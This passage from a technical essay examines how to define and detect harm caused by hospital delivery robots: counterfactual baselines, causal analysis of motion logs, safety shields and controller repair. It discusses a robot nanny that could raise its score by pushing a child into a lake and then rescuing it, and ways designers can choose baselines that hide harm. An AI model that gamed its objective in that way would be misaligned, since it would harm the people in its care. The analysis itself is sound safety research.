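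That is a defensible use of the word, but it makes a poor prohibition. Under it, all 30 idle robots that could have blocked the rolling cart harmed the visitor, so a rule against harm would require them to act as bodyguards. If the default action is staying put, the idle robots no longer count as causing harm, but neither does the robot that stays in the doorway during a fire.

### One swerve, five baselines

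Suppose a child runs out in front of the delivery robot, too close for it to stop. The robot swerves right, misses the child and pushes a shelf onto an adult's foot, breaking a toe. For illustration, let the utility be 1 for an unhurt person, 0.9 for a bruise, 0.7 for the broken toe and 0.4 for a child the robot knocks down. The actual total for the two people is 1.7.

| Baseline | What would have happened | Harm to the adult | Both people together |
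|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing: stays at its dock | Nobody gets hurt | 0.3 | 0.3 worse off |
| Continues its motion | It knocks the child down | 0.3 | 0.3 better off |
| Makes the expected move: staff expect robots to swerve right | The same as in reality | 0 | No difference |
| Follows the proper response: brakes in a straight line | It bruises the child | 0.3 | 0.2 worse off |
| Takes the best action open to it: brakes and steers left into empty space | Nobody gets hurt | 0.3 | 0.3 worse off |

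The verdict on the adult is the same under every baseline except the expected move, because the robot would not have touched the shelf in any of the other four. An action cannot be worse than itself, so any action that matches the default has a harm of zero, just as a robot that makes its expected move has a FeAR score of zero. Under the definition by Beckers and colleagues, with d set to 1, the swerve harms the adult whatever the staff expect, because some alternatives would have left her unhurt.

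The last column varies much more, with the swerve counting as a rescue, an error or neither, depending on the baseline. Adding up people's utilities also obscures that the swerve protected the child but harmed the adult, and Beckers and colleagues doubt that a simple sum of individual harms is always appropriate.

"Does nothing" is ambiguous. If it means that the robot switches off its motors and coasts, the child gets hurt, much as in the second row. Continuing is a dangerous default for a machine already moving. Suppose the robot can only swerve right or drive on, and its designer has set λ to 2. Driving into the child is the default, so it scores 1.4 with no penalty. Swerving scores 1.7 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.1, so the harm-averse robot hits the child.

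The best-action baseline depends on which options the model includes. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in 8 seconds. Its rules require giving the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, so it does not alert him and steers into the safety fence, which injures him. If the car's only alternative was to carry on, Bob would have fared worse, so the harm is not strict. Bob says he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right, adding the option of alerting him to the model makes the harm strict.

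### The push and the rescue

A robot can also do harm and then repair it. Yun, Oren and Croitoru (2022), in *Utility Functions for Human/Robot Interaction*, imagine a robot nanny that scores 0.5 when it has rescued a child from a lake and −0.2 when a child is in the water. Leaving a dry child alone scores 0. If the robot adds up its scores, it gains 0.3 by pushing a child in and then pulling the child out.

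Averaging the scores does not help. A robot that rescues a child it finds in the water averages 0.15. If it then pushes the child back in and repeats the rescue, it still averages 0.15, so it has no reason to stop. Yun and colleagues also try a score that averages only over bad states and ignores the starting situation, which the robot did not create. The single rescue then scores 0 and the repeated one −0.1. This score satisfies a condition they call *non-recovery*, under which later good deeds cannot make up for an earlier loss. But it is never positive, so a rescue scores no better than 0, and none of their three scoring methods has all the properties they would like.

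The same mistake can arise when the baseline changes between actions. Let the child's utility be 1 if dry, 0.9 if wet and rescued, and 0 if drowned. If the designer compares each action with "do nothing from now on", the push counts as a harm of only 0.1, because the rescue follows, and the rescue counts as a benefit of 0.9, because by then the child is drowning. The robot gets a net score of +0.8, even though the child ends up 0.1 worse off than without the push.

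The baseline should therefore be what would have happened if the robot had left the child alone from the start, which gives a harm of 0.1 for the whole sequence. That figure is still too low, because the rescue might have failed. If one rescue in 20 fails, the expected harm at the moment of the push is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.145.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harm at each time step as how much worse one action's outcome is than another's. The paper is about actions that are better on average but worse for some individuals. In the lake example, this kind of comparison would count the push as harm before the rescue could offset it.

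When the outcome is compared with a default utility, the push may not count as harm. H1 fails if the robot dries the child so well that the child ends up no worse off than the default. Beckers and colleagues accept this kind of result for a theft whose victim gets the money back without noticing the loss. An engineer who wants to forbid the push has to include the fright and the time under water in the outcome.

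### Baselines that hide harm

A designer has several ways to keep a robot's actions from being counted as harmful. The simplest is to make the robot's own controller the default with which those actions are compared. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses software to look for brain tumours. The software is more accurate than doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour that a doctor would probably have found, and the patient dies. The hospital argues that using the software is the best policy, so the family may compare the death only with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. A robot's maker could likewise argue that its approved software always swerves right, so any harm may be compared only with outcomes in which the robot swerves right.

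The other ways are less obvious. The designer can count only direct harm, which excuses the robot that startles the driver. The designer can also leave "steer left" out of the robot's options, or lower the default, d, to 0.7 so that a broken toe is no longer below it.

The usual reply is that social norms fix the default, so designers are not free to choose it. A customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe. Richens and colleagues likewise suggest comparing a drug with a placebo to assess harm, and a doctor's conduct with standard clinical practice to assess negligence. Beckers and colleagues think a definition should make disagreement about the default explicit, and they give no general method for settling it.

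Norms rule out the crudest tricks. Nobody in a hospital has agreed to accept broken toes, so people would reject d = 0.7 if it were discussed publicly. But norms are weakest where robots are new. No custom yet determines which way a delivery robot should swerve, and if the maker sells enough robots that swerve right, people will come to expect that.

### Choosing a baseline for one building

The choice of comparison depends first on the purpose of the verdict. To decide whether the adult should receive compensation, a hospital can reasonably compare what happened with what would have happened if the robot had stayed at its dock, because she should not have to bear an injury for the hospital's convenience. To decide whether the robot broke a rule, the hospital does better to compare its action with the proper response. Engineers who want to improve the controller should compare the action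 with the best one available, since that shows what a better robot could have done.

Before the robot arrives, the hospital should write down whichever baseline it picks and define it without reference to what the robot's software does. For a sequence of actions, the comparison should start before the robot first affects the person.

The hospital could then test its chosen baseline on about 20 invented cases, including the swerve and the push into the lake. Staff, patients and visitors would judge each case without knowing the formula's result. If they agree with one another but the formula gives a different answer, the baseline is wrong for that hospital. If they still disagree after accepting the same account of what would have happened, the dispute is about what people there owe one another, and someone with authority over the hospital has to decide it.

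## Finding causes in recorded motion

An investigator comparing a robot's conduct with any baseline has to work out a second trajectory that is not in the robot's log. This was easy when five yes-or-no variables described the shoved cart, but a log records positions, speeds and commands many times a second.

Suppose the log shows that the robot pushed the cart for half a second and released it at 1.8 m/s. Friction slowed the cart at 0.3 m/s², so after 4 m it was still moving at √(1.8² − 2 × 0.3 × 4) = 0.92 m/s. The cart broke the visitor's ankle 2.9 s after the robot let go.

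### One shove or fifty commands

If the controller sends 100 commands a second, the shove consists of 50 commands, each of which adds 0.036 m/s to the cart's speed. The cart would have stopped short of the visitor only if the robot had released it at less than √(2 × 0.3 × 4) = 1.55 m/s. No single command passes the but-for test, because leaving out one does not slow the cart enough. At least seven must be left out. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, any seven of the commands together are therefore a cause, which gives the hospital 99,884,400 correct answers but no useful one.

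The robot could also have pushed a little more gently, or a little later, when the visitor might have moved on. Force and time are continuous, so the investigator can vary the push in infinitely many ways.

The controller adjusts its commands in response to what it measures. If its target release speed is 1.8 m/s and one command is missing, it may issue stronger commands afterward and still reach that speed. To test whether a command made a difference, the investigator therefore has to rerun the controller without it, rather than just delete it from the log.

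### Models with infinitely many variables

Recording more often only increases the number of variables, and a continuous trajectory has infinitely many. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) shows that structural equations can then have more than one solution. Suppose X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃ and so on forever, where each variable is 0 or 1. No variable depends on itself, yet the equations have two solutions, all zeros and all ones. Motion has the same structure. The cart's position at each instant depends on earlier instants, and there is always another instant in between, so there is no immediately preceding value to calculate it from.

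An engineer can avoid this by advancing time in small steps. But Peters and Halpern object that she then has to invent approximate equations for every new system and check that her conclusions do not depend on the step size.

Their alternative, a *generalized structural-equations model*, is a function that takes a context and an intervention and returns the possible outcomes. It doesn't need to contain equations. The main requirement is that the outcomes agree with the values the intervention set. In the example, the context includes the floor and the visitor's position, and the intervention sets the release speed v. The function returns the cart's whole trajectory, in which the cart has travelled v·t − 0.15t² metres after t seconds, until it stops. With v = 1.5 m/s, the cart stops after 3.75 m, 25 cm short of the visitor.

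Peters and Halpern show that such models can represent both differential equations and hybrid systems. By their definition, a robot simulator that accepts changes to its inputs is already a model of this kind. However, these models need not have a graph of which variable affects which, so many standard tools for analysing causes do not apply.

The engineer also lists the interventions she will allow in the model. If she allows only a full shove or no shove, the 99,884,400 causes reduce to one. If she also allows gentler shoves, the verdict can cover how hard the robot pushed. Limiting the interventions makes the problem manageable, but she has to defend her list, as with the choice of variables in the fifth view.

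The paper applies Halpern's definition of an actual cause to the new models almost unchanged, because the definition refers only to interventions and their outcomes. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) say in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* that Halpern and Peters gave no definition of actual cause, but the Halpern and Peters paper they cite is a different one, from 2022.

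### A reactor that overheats

Khan and colleagues use the *situation calculus*, a logic that describes a history as a sequence of actions. Between actions, quantities such as temperature can change continuously, at a rate that depends on which yes-or-no conditions hold. Their example is a simplified nuclear reactor whose core starts at −50 degrees. The core heats by 35 degrees per second if a pipe has ruptured, by 55 if the cooling system has failed, and by 100 if both have happened.

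| Time | Event | Core temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | The pipe ruptures | −50 |
| 15 s | The cooling system fails | 300 |
| 20 s | Somebody measures the radiation | 800 |
| 26 s | Somebody repairs the pipe | 1,400 |

The core reached 1,000 degrees at 22 s. The last event before that was the radiation measurement, but it had no effect on the temperature. To find the cause, Khan and colleagues therefore first identify the interval in which the core reached 1,000 degrees for good, then the condition that set the rate of heating during that interval, and finally the action that brought about that condition. The core was heating at 100 degrees per second because both faults were present. The rupture contributed, but the cooling failure is the *primary cause* because it completed the combination.

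The ordinary but-for test gives the same result. Without the cooling failure, the core would have reached only 685 degrees by 26 s. But suppose nobody repairs the pipe and the history ends with another radiation measurement at 40 s. The rupture would then bring the core to 1,000 degrees at 35 s even without the cooling failure. The but-for test fails here, and the event that makes it fail comes before the primary cause, not after it as in the case of the two carts.

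Khan and colleagues modify the test to deal with such cases. They replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing, then do the same with any new primary cause in the altered history, until none is left. In the longer history, they would replace the cooling failure first and then the rupture, after which the core stays at −50 degrees. They prove that, if no condition that changes the temperature is in force at the start, either the effect always disappears or the remaining actions become impossible to carry out.

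They acknowledge that this theorem does not prove their definition correct. It would also hold if they had defined the cause as the last action in the history that does anything.

In the hospital, the definition gives the right answer for the shoved cart, because the shove set the cart rolling. It does worse in the blocked doorway, where the continuous quantity is the amount of smoke the porter inhales, which rises while there is a fire and the door is blocked. If the robot stops in the doorway after the fire starts, its stop is the primary cause. If it parked there an hour before the fire, the fire is the primary cause, because it was the second of the two conditions to be met. A hospital would want to count the robot's stop as a cause in both cases.

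The definition also allows at most one primary cause for each effect, so two robots pushing a cart together cannot both count as the primary cause of its motion. The paper leaves indirect causes to future work, but a rule against indirect harm would depend on identifying them.

### Causes as patterns in a trace

Another line of research describes the cause with a formula instead of a list of events. In *Temporal Causality in Reactive Systems* (2022), Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues define cause and effect as properties of a *trace*, the record of one run of the system. The cause is a property of the system's inputs, and the effect is one of its outputs' properties. To test a suspected cause, they compare the actual trace with the most similar traces that lack it.

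For the 50 push commands, the property "the robot gives at least 44 push commands" passes this comparison. The most similar traces without it have 43, which release the cart at 1.548 m/s, and the cart stops just short of the visitor. "At least 50 push commands" fails, because with 49 the cart still hits her. The 44-command property replaces almost a hundred million groups of commands and also shows how much pushing was too much.

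Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024) add real time in *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations*. MITL is a timed logic related to STL, but its basic statements are true-or-false facts rather than conditions on continuous quantities. In their analysis, a cause can be a delay as well as an action. If a robot has to leave a doorway within 5 s of an alarm and takes 9 s, the delay can be the cause of the violation.

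Given the formula "the distance between the cart and any person is always greater than zero", the causation monitor that Zhang and colleagues introduced for STL marks the moment when the cart reaches the visitor. It cannot mark the shove 2.9 s earlier, because the formula contains no term for the shove. If an orderly had pushed the cart instead, the monitor would mark the same moment.

### Searching through thousands of runs

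An investigator with many recorded runs can look for the comparison among them. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, turn Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition into a formula about three kinds of run. With c for the suspected cause and e for the injury or other failure, it requires that:

1. in the actual run, c happens before e: ¬e U (c and F e);
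2. in some alternative run, neither ever happens: G (not c and not e);
3. e also follows in every run that contains c and matches the actual run on the variables linking c to e, even if other variables differ.

They leave out the requirement that the cause be minimal, so "the robot shoved the cart and beeped" can pass.

Another weakness of the printed formula is that it requires the alternative run to differ from the actual one, but not to be otherwise similar. Suppose the robot beeped before the shove, and in another run it neither beeped nor shoved. If the variables that have to match include the cart's motion, the beep alone meets all three conditions. The data-search version of their software is stricter because it looks for runs with the same features apart from the suspected decision.

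The simplest example is a car in a valley that has to reach a flag on a hill. At the starting position, gravity takes 0.0025 off the car's speed in each time step and the engine can add only 0.001, so the car has to roll backwards first to gain momentum. In one run, the neural network that drives the car accelerates towards the flag at the first step and never reaches it. In another, the car first accelerates away from the flag and succeeds. The program reports the first acceleration as the cause of the failure.

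Checking every combination of runs would take too long. Deciding actual causation is DP-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour shorten the search by *abstraction and refinement*. For the actual and alternative runs, their program first searches a small sample and adds more runs only if it finds nothing. To check the condition on all similar runs, it merges nearly identical states so that it can check many runs at once. If the check fails because of a merged state that matches no real one, the program removes that state and tries again. Any cause it reports is also a cause in the full set of runs, but the search may never end.

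They tested the method on the car, a simulated lunar lander and a simulated F-16 fighter jet. For the lander, the method handled 80,000 runs in under 250 s. A general-purpose logic solver working on the complete data exceeded the 1,200 s time limit at 20,000 runs, and a plain data search exceeded it at 55,000. With 1,000 runs of the car, the method took 28 rounds and 1.02 s when its first sample was 1% of the runs, but only 2 rounds and 0.10 s when it was 10%.

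The causes the program identifies are less certain than its running times. In one comparison, two landers had drifted to the same position left of the landing pad. One fired its main engine and missed the pad, while the other fired its left engine and landed. The program identifies firing the main engine as the cause of the miss. But the two landers had different controllers, so the successful landing may also depend on what the second controller did afterwards. To isolate the effect of the engine choice, the investigator would have to change that choice and then let the same controller continue flying.

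### Motion with noise

Wheels slip and sensor readings contain errors, so the same command can have different results. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) replaces the set of runs with a *Markov chain*, a model in which each state leads to others with fixed probabilities. It uses a definition by the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn, under which a cause must make the effect more probable than it would be in any comparable situation without the cause.

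In their example with the car in the valley, noise puts the car into a state where it is slow and accelerating towards the flag half the time. From that state it fails with a probability of 0.69, compared with 0.3 otherwise. They calculate a probability of 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.345 for failing by way of that state and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for failing without it, so the state is a cause.

Both figures include the probability of getting into the state, which is a problem for rare events. If noise led to the slow state only one time in ten, the same calculation would give 0.069 and 0.27. The state would no longer count as a cause, although the car would still be more than twice as likely to fail from it. A robot that shoved a cart once in a thousand trips could be cleared of causing harm in the same way. For a hospital, a better test would compare the risk of injury after a shove with the risk without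 one.

The table gives the running times for the largest model of each kind. The last column uses the faster of two ways to refine the model.

| Model | States | Full model | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the valley | 27,547 | 18.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar lander | 47,915 | 39.2 s | 9.9 s |
| F-16 reaching a set speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
| F-16 reaching a set altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

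Models with similar numbers of states can take very different times to analyze. A lander model with 14,200 states took 37 s without abstraction, while the F-16 model of about the same size took more than two and a half hours. Rafieioskouei and colleagues attribute the difference to the F-16 models' longer sequences of states with fewer branches. A detailed robot log is also a long sequence, so a hospital's analysis should take closer to the F-16 times.

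The team made these chains by adding random noise to simulators that had none. The experiments are good evidence of how long the method takes to run, but they do not show that it finds the right causes when the noise comes from real floors and sensors.

The causes can also be hard to act on. In one F-16 example, the cause of a failure is a state with an altitude of 1,293 feet, a speed of 610 and a particular angle and acceleration. Failure is certain from that state, but the aircraft reached it partly because of turbulence, so the result does not show whether the controller did anything wrong.

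### Obstacles that made a car crash

Two 2026 papers with researchers at King's College London examine which parts of the surroundings led to a failure. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* by Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, a neural network steers a simulated car along a track with obstacles. After the car crashes, a program looks for a *sufficient explanation*, a minimal set of obstacles that leads to the same crash when all the others are removed.

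Elimelech and colleagues treat two crashes as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. If any crash counted, the program might remove an obstacle and wrongly classify it as irrelevant because the car then hit a different one. If the whole trajectory had to match, the smallest change would make it a different crash. Their explanation also excludes obstacles the car never observed, since these cannot have influenced its steering.

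The tests covered 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. One method tries every subset of the observed obstacles. The other removes obstacles at random in 100 or more simulated runs to estimate each one's degree of responsibility, then tries the most responsible ones first and trims the result. The table gives medians.

| Obstacles | Size of explanation | Runs, every subset | Runs, guided with 100 samples | Runs, guided with 200 samples |
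|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 |

Both methods found explanations of the same median size. The paper says the guided search needs fewer runs, but its figures show this only for some settings. The guided search was slower with six obstacles, and with 15 it was faster only above 100 samples.

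Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, let the program move obstacles as well as remove them. This gives a finer measure of responsibility. In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so all five had the maximum degree of 1. The new measure, *distance-weighted responsibility*, is

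1/(1 + d)

where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash. The five scores became 0.90, 0.66, 0.55, 0.38 and 0.36. The three highest belonged to the obstacles in the sufficient explanation. A score of 0.90 corresponds to a d of only 0.11, so a small shift would have been enough.

The team tested the measure on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, on 15 kinds of track with 10 to 14 obstacles. The search needed fewer simulated runs with the new measure than with the old one. The team also scored how early each ranking covered all the possible explanations of a crash. The new measure scored higher in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and the two measures tied in the remaining one.

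This is strong evidence that distance helps the search in these simulators, but Yaacov and colleagues changed only positions. The case of the shoved cart would require comparing a change in speed with a change in position. Releasing the cart 0.25 m/s more slowly would have prevented the injury, and so would moving the visitor half a metre to the side. If speeds are measured in metres per second, the shove scores 0.80 and the visitor's position 0.67. Switching to kilometres per hour lowers the shove's score to 0.53, which makes the visitor appear more responsible than the robot. Before using such scores, the hospital would have to decide how much speed is equivalent to a metre.

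### What a log of the shoved cart can settle

The methods would give quite different answers for the shoved cart.

| Method | What it needs besides the log | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causation monitor | A formula | The moment when the cart reaches the visitor |
| Primary cause | A list of actions and a rule for how the cart rolls | The shove |
| Search through runs | Comparable runs without a shove | The shove, if such runs exist |
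| Sufficient explanation | A simulator that includes the robot's controller | The cart and the visitor |
| Distance-weighted responsibility | The same simulator and a measure of distance | A ranking of the cart and the visitor |

As the King's College teams use them, the last two methods cannot show that the robot caused harm, because they keep its controller fixed and vary only the surroundings. An engineer can use them to find out what confuses the controller, but they don't help a hospital determine whether the robot broke the visitor's ankle, because they treat her as part of the surroundings and therefore as part of the explanation of her own injury.

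Only the monitor works without information about what else could have happened, and it does not identify a cause. The other methods need a model or other runs in addition to the log. The model can be simple in this case, because the log shows that the cart was at rest before the shove, and a cart at rest on a level floor stays there. A single replay without the shove therefore leaves the visitor unhurt, whatever the exact friction. If nobody else was near the cart, the investigator does not need a sophisticated search.

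Answers to questions about degree are more sensitive to small errors in the model. According to the model, the cart would have stopped 25 cm short of her if the robot had released it at 1.5 m/s. But if friction slows the cart by 0.28 m/s² instead of 0.3, it rolls 4.02 m and still reaches her. Before concluding that the robot pushed too hard, an investigator should rerun the replay with all the friction values that fit the log.

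The replay also has to include whatever else the robot would have done. If the robot's task was to get past the cart, it might have shoved the cart a second later. The investigator then has to decide whether to forbid shoving for the rest of the replay, which is a choice of baseline.

### People who react

None of these experiments includes a person who reacts to the robot. The causes the programs found are control actions, vehicle states and obstacles, and the obstacles stay where the simulator puts them. A person's reaction could matter even in the shoved-cart case. If the robot had released the cart at 1.6 m/s, the cart would have taken 4 s instead of 2.9 s to reach the visitor, who might have used the extra second to step aside.

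In the loading bay, whether the robot's sudden stop counts as a cause depends on how the replay treats the driver's reaction. If the investigator removes the stop but keeps the driver's recorded path, she still jumps into the path of the forklift truck, though nothing has startled her, and the robot appears to have had nothing to do with it. If the replay instead includes a rule that she jumps only when startled, she stays where she is when the stop is removed, so the stop is a cause. The investigator has to supply this rule because the log doesn't contain it.

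The investigator could estimate the rule by experiment. Suppose drivers jump in 30% of cases when a robot stops half a metre away, and in 0.1% of comparable moments when it does not. If a stop never keeps anybody from jumping, the probability that a driver who jumped would otherwise have stayed put is (30 − 0.1)/30, or 99.7%. If 10% of drivers jump even when the robot does not stop, because the forklift's horn startles them, the probability falls to 67%, although the robot's log could be identical in both cases.

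## Whether a causal prohibition can be enforced before the robot acts

Suppose that in each of two loading bays, a delivery robot stops half a metre from a driver just as a forklift truck sounds its horn, and the driver jumps into the forklift's path. Every recorded position, speed and sound is the same in both bays. However, the first driver jumps because of the robot, while the second has not noticed the robot and jumps because of the horn.

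Let S mean that the robot stops, H that the horn sounds and J that the driver jumps. In the first bay J = S, and in the second J = H. All three variables are 1 in both bays. If we set S to 0, the first driver does not jump, but the second still does. The robot's stop is therefore a cause of the first injury but not of the second, whichever other variables we hold fixed.

An STL formula is either true of both recordings or false of both, so a monitor checking any formula meant to express "the robot caused the injury" gives the wrong verdict for one of the two bays. Recording more often does not help, and extra sensors help only if they show what each driver was reacting to.

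### Why the recording is not enough

A *hyperproperty* is a condition that relates several runs of a system to one another. According to Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, counterfactual causation is a hyperproperty because we have to compare the actual run with similar runs that lack the suspected cause. According to *Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (2022), doing this under Halpern and Pearl's definition requires changing the system's state and then following its transition function. This function is the rule that determines what happens next, and a recording does not contain it.

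*Explainability Requirements as Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2025) gives an example in which the same recorded events satisfy a requirement in one version of a system and violate it in another. The requirement is that rejected job applicants know of some change that would have got them an offer. An applicant applies for an IT job when the recruiter wants somebody for sales, and gets no offer. The requirement is met in the version where the applicant afterwards sees what the recruiter wanted, and violated in the version where the applicant never does. The two versions differ in what the applicant can observe, whereas the two loading bays differ in how the drivers react, but in both examples the recording alone is not enough to reach a verdict.

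Continuous motion adds a difficulty. Suppose we want to know whether the visitor's ankle broke because the robot released the cart at 1.5 m/s or more. We would look for the most similar run with a slower release, but there isn't one, because 1.49 m/s is closer than 1.4, 1.499 is closer still, and so on. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (Finkbeiner and Siber, 2023) handles such cases with an idea from the philosopher David Lewis. The idea is to find a threshold beyond which every closer run without the suspected cause also lacks the injury. Such a threshold exists here, because the cart stops short of the visitor at every speed below 1.5 m/s.

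An engineer can still use STL if she chooses the causal model in advance. If she assumes that drivers jump only because of robots, then "the robot stops within a metre, the driver jumps and the forklift hits the driver" is an ordinary formula that identifies the injuries the robot caused under that model. The formula classifies the first driver's injury correctly but not the second's. A shield depends on its model even more than a monitor does, because it must allow or block an action before any injury has occurred.

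### Forbidding every possible injury

Before each action, the most cautious shield computes the reachable sets of the robot, every movable object and every person. It rejects the action if an injury is possible anywhere in those sets.

This soon rules out nearly everything the robot could do with the cart. Suppose people stand at random along a corridor, one every 5 m on average, and the robot lets go of the cart at 1 m/s. If friction slows the cart by at least 0.3 m/s², it rolls up to 1.67 m, and somebody walking at 1.5 m/s could come 5 m towards it before it stops. The robot therefore needs 6.67 m of clear floor ahead, which it has 26% of the time. If friction might slow the cart by as little as 0.1 m/s², the cart could roll 5 m while the person walks 15 m, so the robot needs 20 m, which it has 2% of the time. If the floor might slope down by 2°, the cart might never stop, so no clear distance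 is enough.

These figures cover only a cart that rolls freely. An orderly 3 m away could also reach the cart in 2 s and push it into somebody. A shield that looks more than a few seconds ahead must therefore reject any action that moves the cart. It must also reject leaving the cart alone, because the orderly could push it then too, so the robot has no permitted action.

A shield that forbids everything can't be fixed by limiting it to actions that make an injury possible when it would otherwise have been impossible. The orderly could have pushed the cart into the visitor anyway, so an injury was already possible, and the limited shield would permit every shove. It would forbid nothing, because worst-case reasoning treats a likely injury and a one-in-a-million injury alike.

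In practice, the engineer has to list the routes to injury that the shield considers. The earlier rule for releasing a cart includes free rolling but leaves out orderlies. It is a good rule for objects the engineer knows about, but it misses every route she didn't list.

### Limiting the probability of causing an injury

A shield could instead estimate how likely an action is to cause an injury:

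1. It draws a possible future at random from a model of friction, people's movements and their reactions.
2. It simulates that future with the proposed action.
3. It simulates the same future with a baseline action, such as waiting.
4. It counts the future against the action if somebody gets hurt only in the first simulation.

After many repetitions, the shield rejects the action if the share of such futures exceeds a limit, say 0.1%.

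Suppose again that drivers in the loading bay jump 30% of the time when the robot stops half a metre away and 0.1% of the time otherwise, and that a forklift is passing 5% of the time. Stopping there leads to an injury in 1.5% of futures, and waiting round the corner leads to one in 0.005%, so the shield rejects the stop. If no forklifts are running that day, the shield permits the same stop, which a distance rule would still forbid.

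The estimate is only as accurate as the model of the driver. If the engineer wrongly assumes that drivers jump 1% of the time, the estimate falls to about 0.05% and the shield permits the stop. The method also shares a weakness of the but-for test. If two robots are about to push the same cart, each shield calculates that the other robot would break the visitor's ankle anyway, so both shields permit the push.

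Computing time is a further obstacle. To show with 95% confidence that the probability of injury is below 0.1%, the shield must simulate about 3,000 futures without an injury. At 10 ms each, that takes 30 s on one processor, while the example robot decides every 0.1 s. A 0.1% limit is also too high for a robot that takes 1,000 such risks a day, since it could injure one person a day on average. A limit of one in a million would require about 3 million simulated futures.

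Learned models of the world are not yet a fast substitute. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) cites earlier work in which planning with a model's internal representations took 16 s per action, compared with about 4 minutes for a method based on the Cosmos model. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 26 m in 16 s. An engineer could run many of the simulations in advance and store the results in a table, as Liu and colleagues did with pedestrians' reachable sets, but the table would have to cover every arrangement of carts, doors and people that matters.

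### Penalising lost options or expected harm

A designer can also leave every action available but penalize the harmful ones. The penalty might be the expected harm relative to a baseline, or a FeAR score, which measures how much the robot restricts other people's movements.

George and colleagues simulated a crowd of eight agents and let one of them choose its move by FeAR. Four of the agents cross paths in a ring, so each has to get out of another's way. The agent using FeAR tries a grid of accelerations, calculates how each would affect the other seven agents, and picks the best one that avoids a collision. The scene shows how a cautious shield could cause problems. If one of the four stays put, another runs into it, and if they are all too cautious, they end up in gridlock.

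The test is only a demonstration, however. It uses one invented scene, in which the agent predicts exactly what everyone else will do. It does not measure injuries or delays over many runs, so it is not evidence that FeAR makes a robot safer.

A penalty also doesn't guarantee that the robot will avoid causing harm, because the robot can weigh the penalty against the reward for its task. If a delivery earns 1 point and an injury loses 100, the robot will accept a 0.5% chance of injury to make the delivery, since the expected penalty is half a point. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points stops this, but it may also keep the robot from entering a busy corridor.

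### Learned shares of responsibility

A *control barrier function* is a margin h that is positive or zero in safe states, together with a limit on how fast h may shrink. The limit tightens as h approaches zero, so the system never leaves the safe states. For example, let h be the distance between a robot and a person minus 0.5 m, and let h shrink by at most h metres per second. When they are 2.5 m apart, h is 2, so the distance between them may shrink by at most 2 m/s.

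If a robot and a person may approach each other at a combined speed of at most 2 m/s, a worst-case controller that assumes the person walks at 1.6 m/s limits the robot to 0.4 m/s. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, call such constraints highly conservative and instead divide the duty to slow down between the two. With equal shares, each may approach at 1 m/s. If the robot takes on an extra 0.4 m/s of the duty, it may approach at 0.6 m/s and the person at 1.4 m/s. The adjustments to the two shares may depend on the situation, but their sum must not be negative, so that the combined speed stays within the limit.

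The proof adds up the constraints on all parties, so it holds only if every party meets its own. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves at 0.6 m/s, they approach each other at 2.2 m/s and the guarantee no longer applies.

Cosner and colleagues learn the shares of responsibility from recordings of human drivers. Their program looks for the smallest adjustments under which the recorded drivers kept to their constraints. This is hard because a recording does not show whether a driver slowed down to avoid a collision or wanted to go slower anyway. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines a party as more responsible the further it is willing to deviate from what it wanted to do.

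Cosner and colleagues tested their method on real driving data and also propose using it to analyse unsafe driving after it happens. George and colleagues object that it cannot assign responsibility for past events, because it does not explicitly consider what responsibility is. The objection is convincing because the shares of responsibility the method learns describe what drivers usually do. If most drivers in the data cut in and rely on others to brake, the method will give the car behind a larger share.

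The method does not remove the problem of indirect harm either. For the cart, the engineer would base h on the gap between the cart and the visitor. Once the robot has let go of the cart, moving its wheels does not change that gap, so it cannot do its share. The constraint has to apply before the release and subtract from the gap the distance the cart would roll, which leads back to the release rule.

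### Repairing the controller

If causal analysis is too slow for a shield, engineers can run it after an injury and change the controller to prevent another. *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to a neural network that drives the simulated car in the valley. The car had failed to reach its flag within 110 time steps, as a condition written in STL required.

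Their program treats the network as a black box. It divides the car's possible positions and speeds into 252 cells and records in a table which of 20 levels of acceleration the network chooses in each cell. It then tries random tables until one gets the car to the flag. It changes that table back towards the original one step at a time, keeping each step that still lets the car reach the flag. The program reports the remaining differences as the cause, and the new table is the repair.

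In the reported example, 153 of the 252 cells changed. The last stage took 1,231 steps and 9,149 s on one processor core, or 880 steps and 4,965 s with a binary search. Running the simulator took up nearly all of that time. The repaired controller reached the flag, as did two other repaired controllers.

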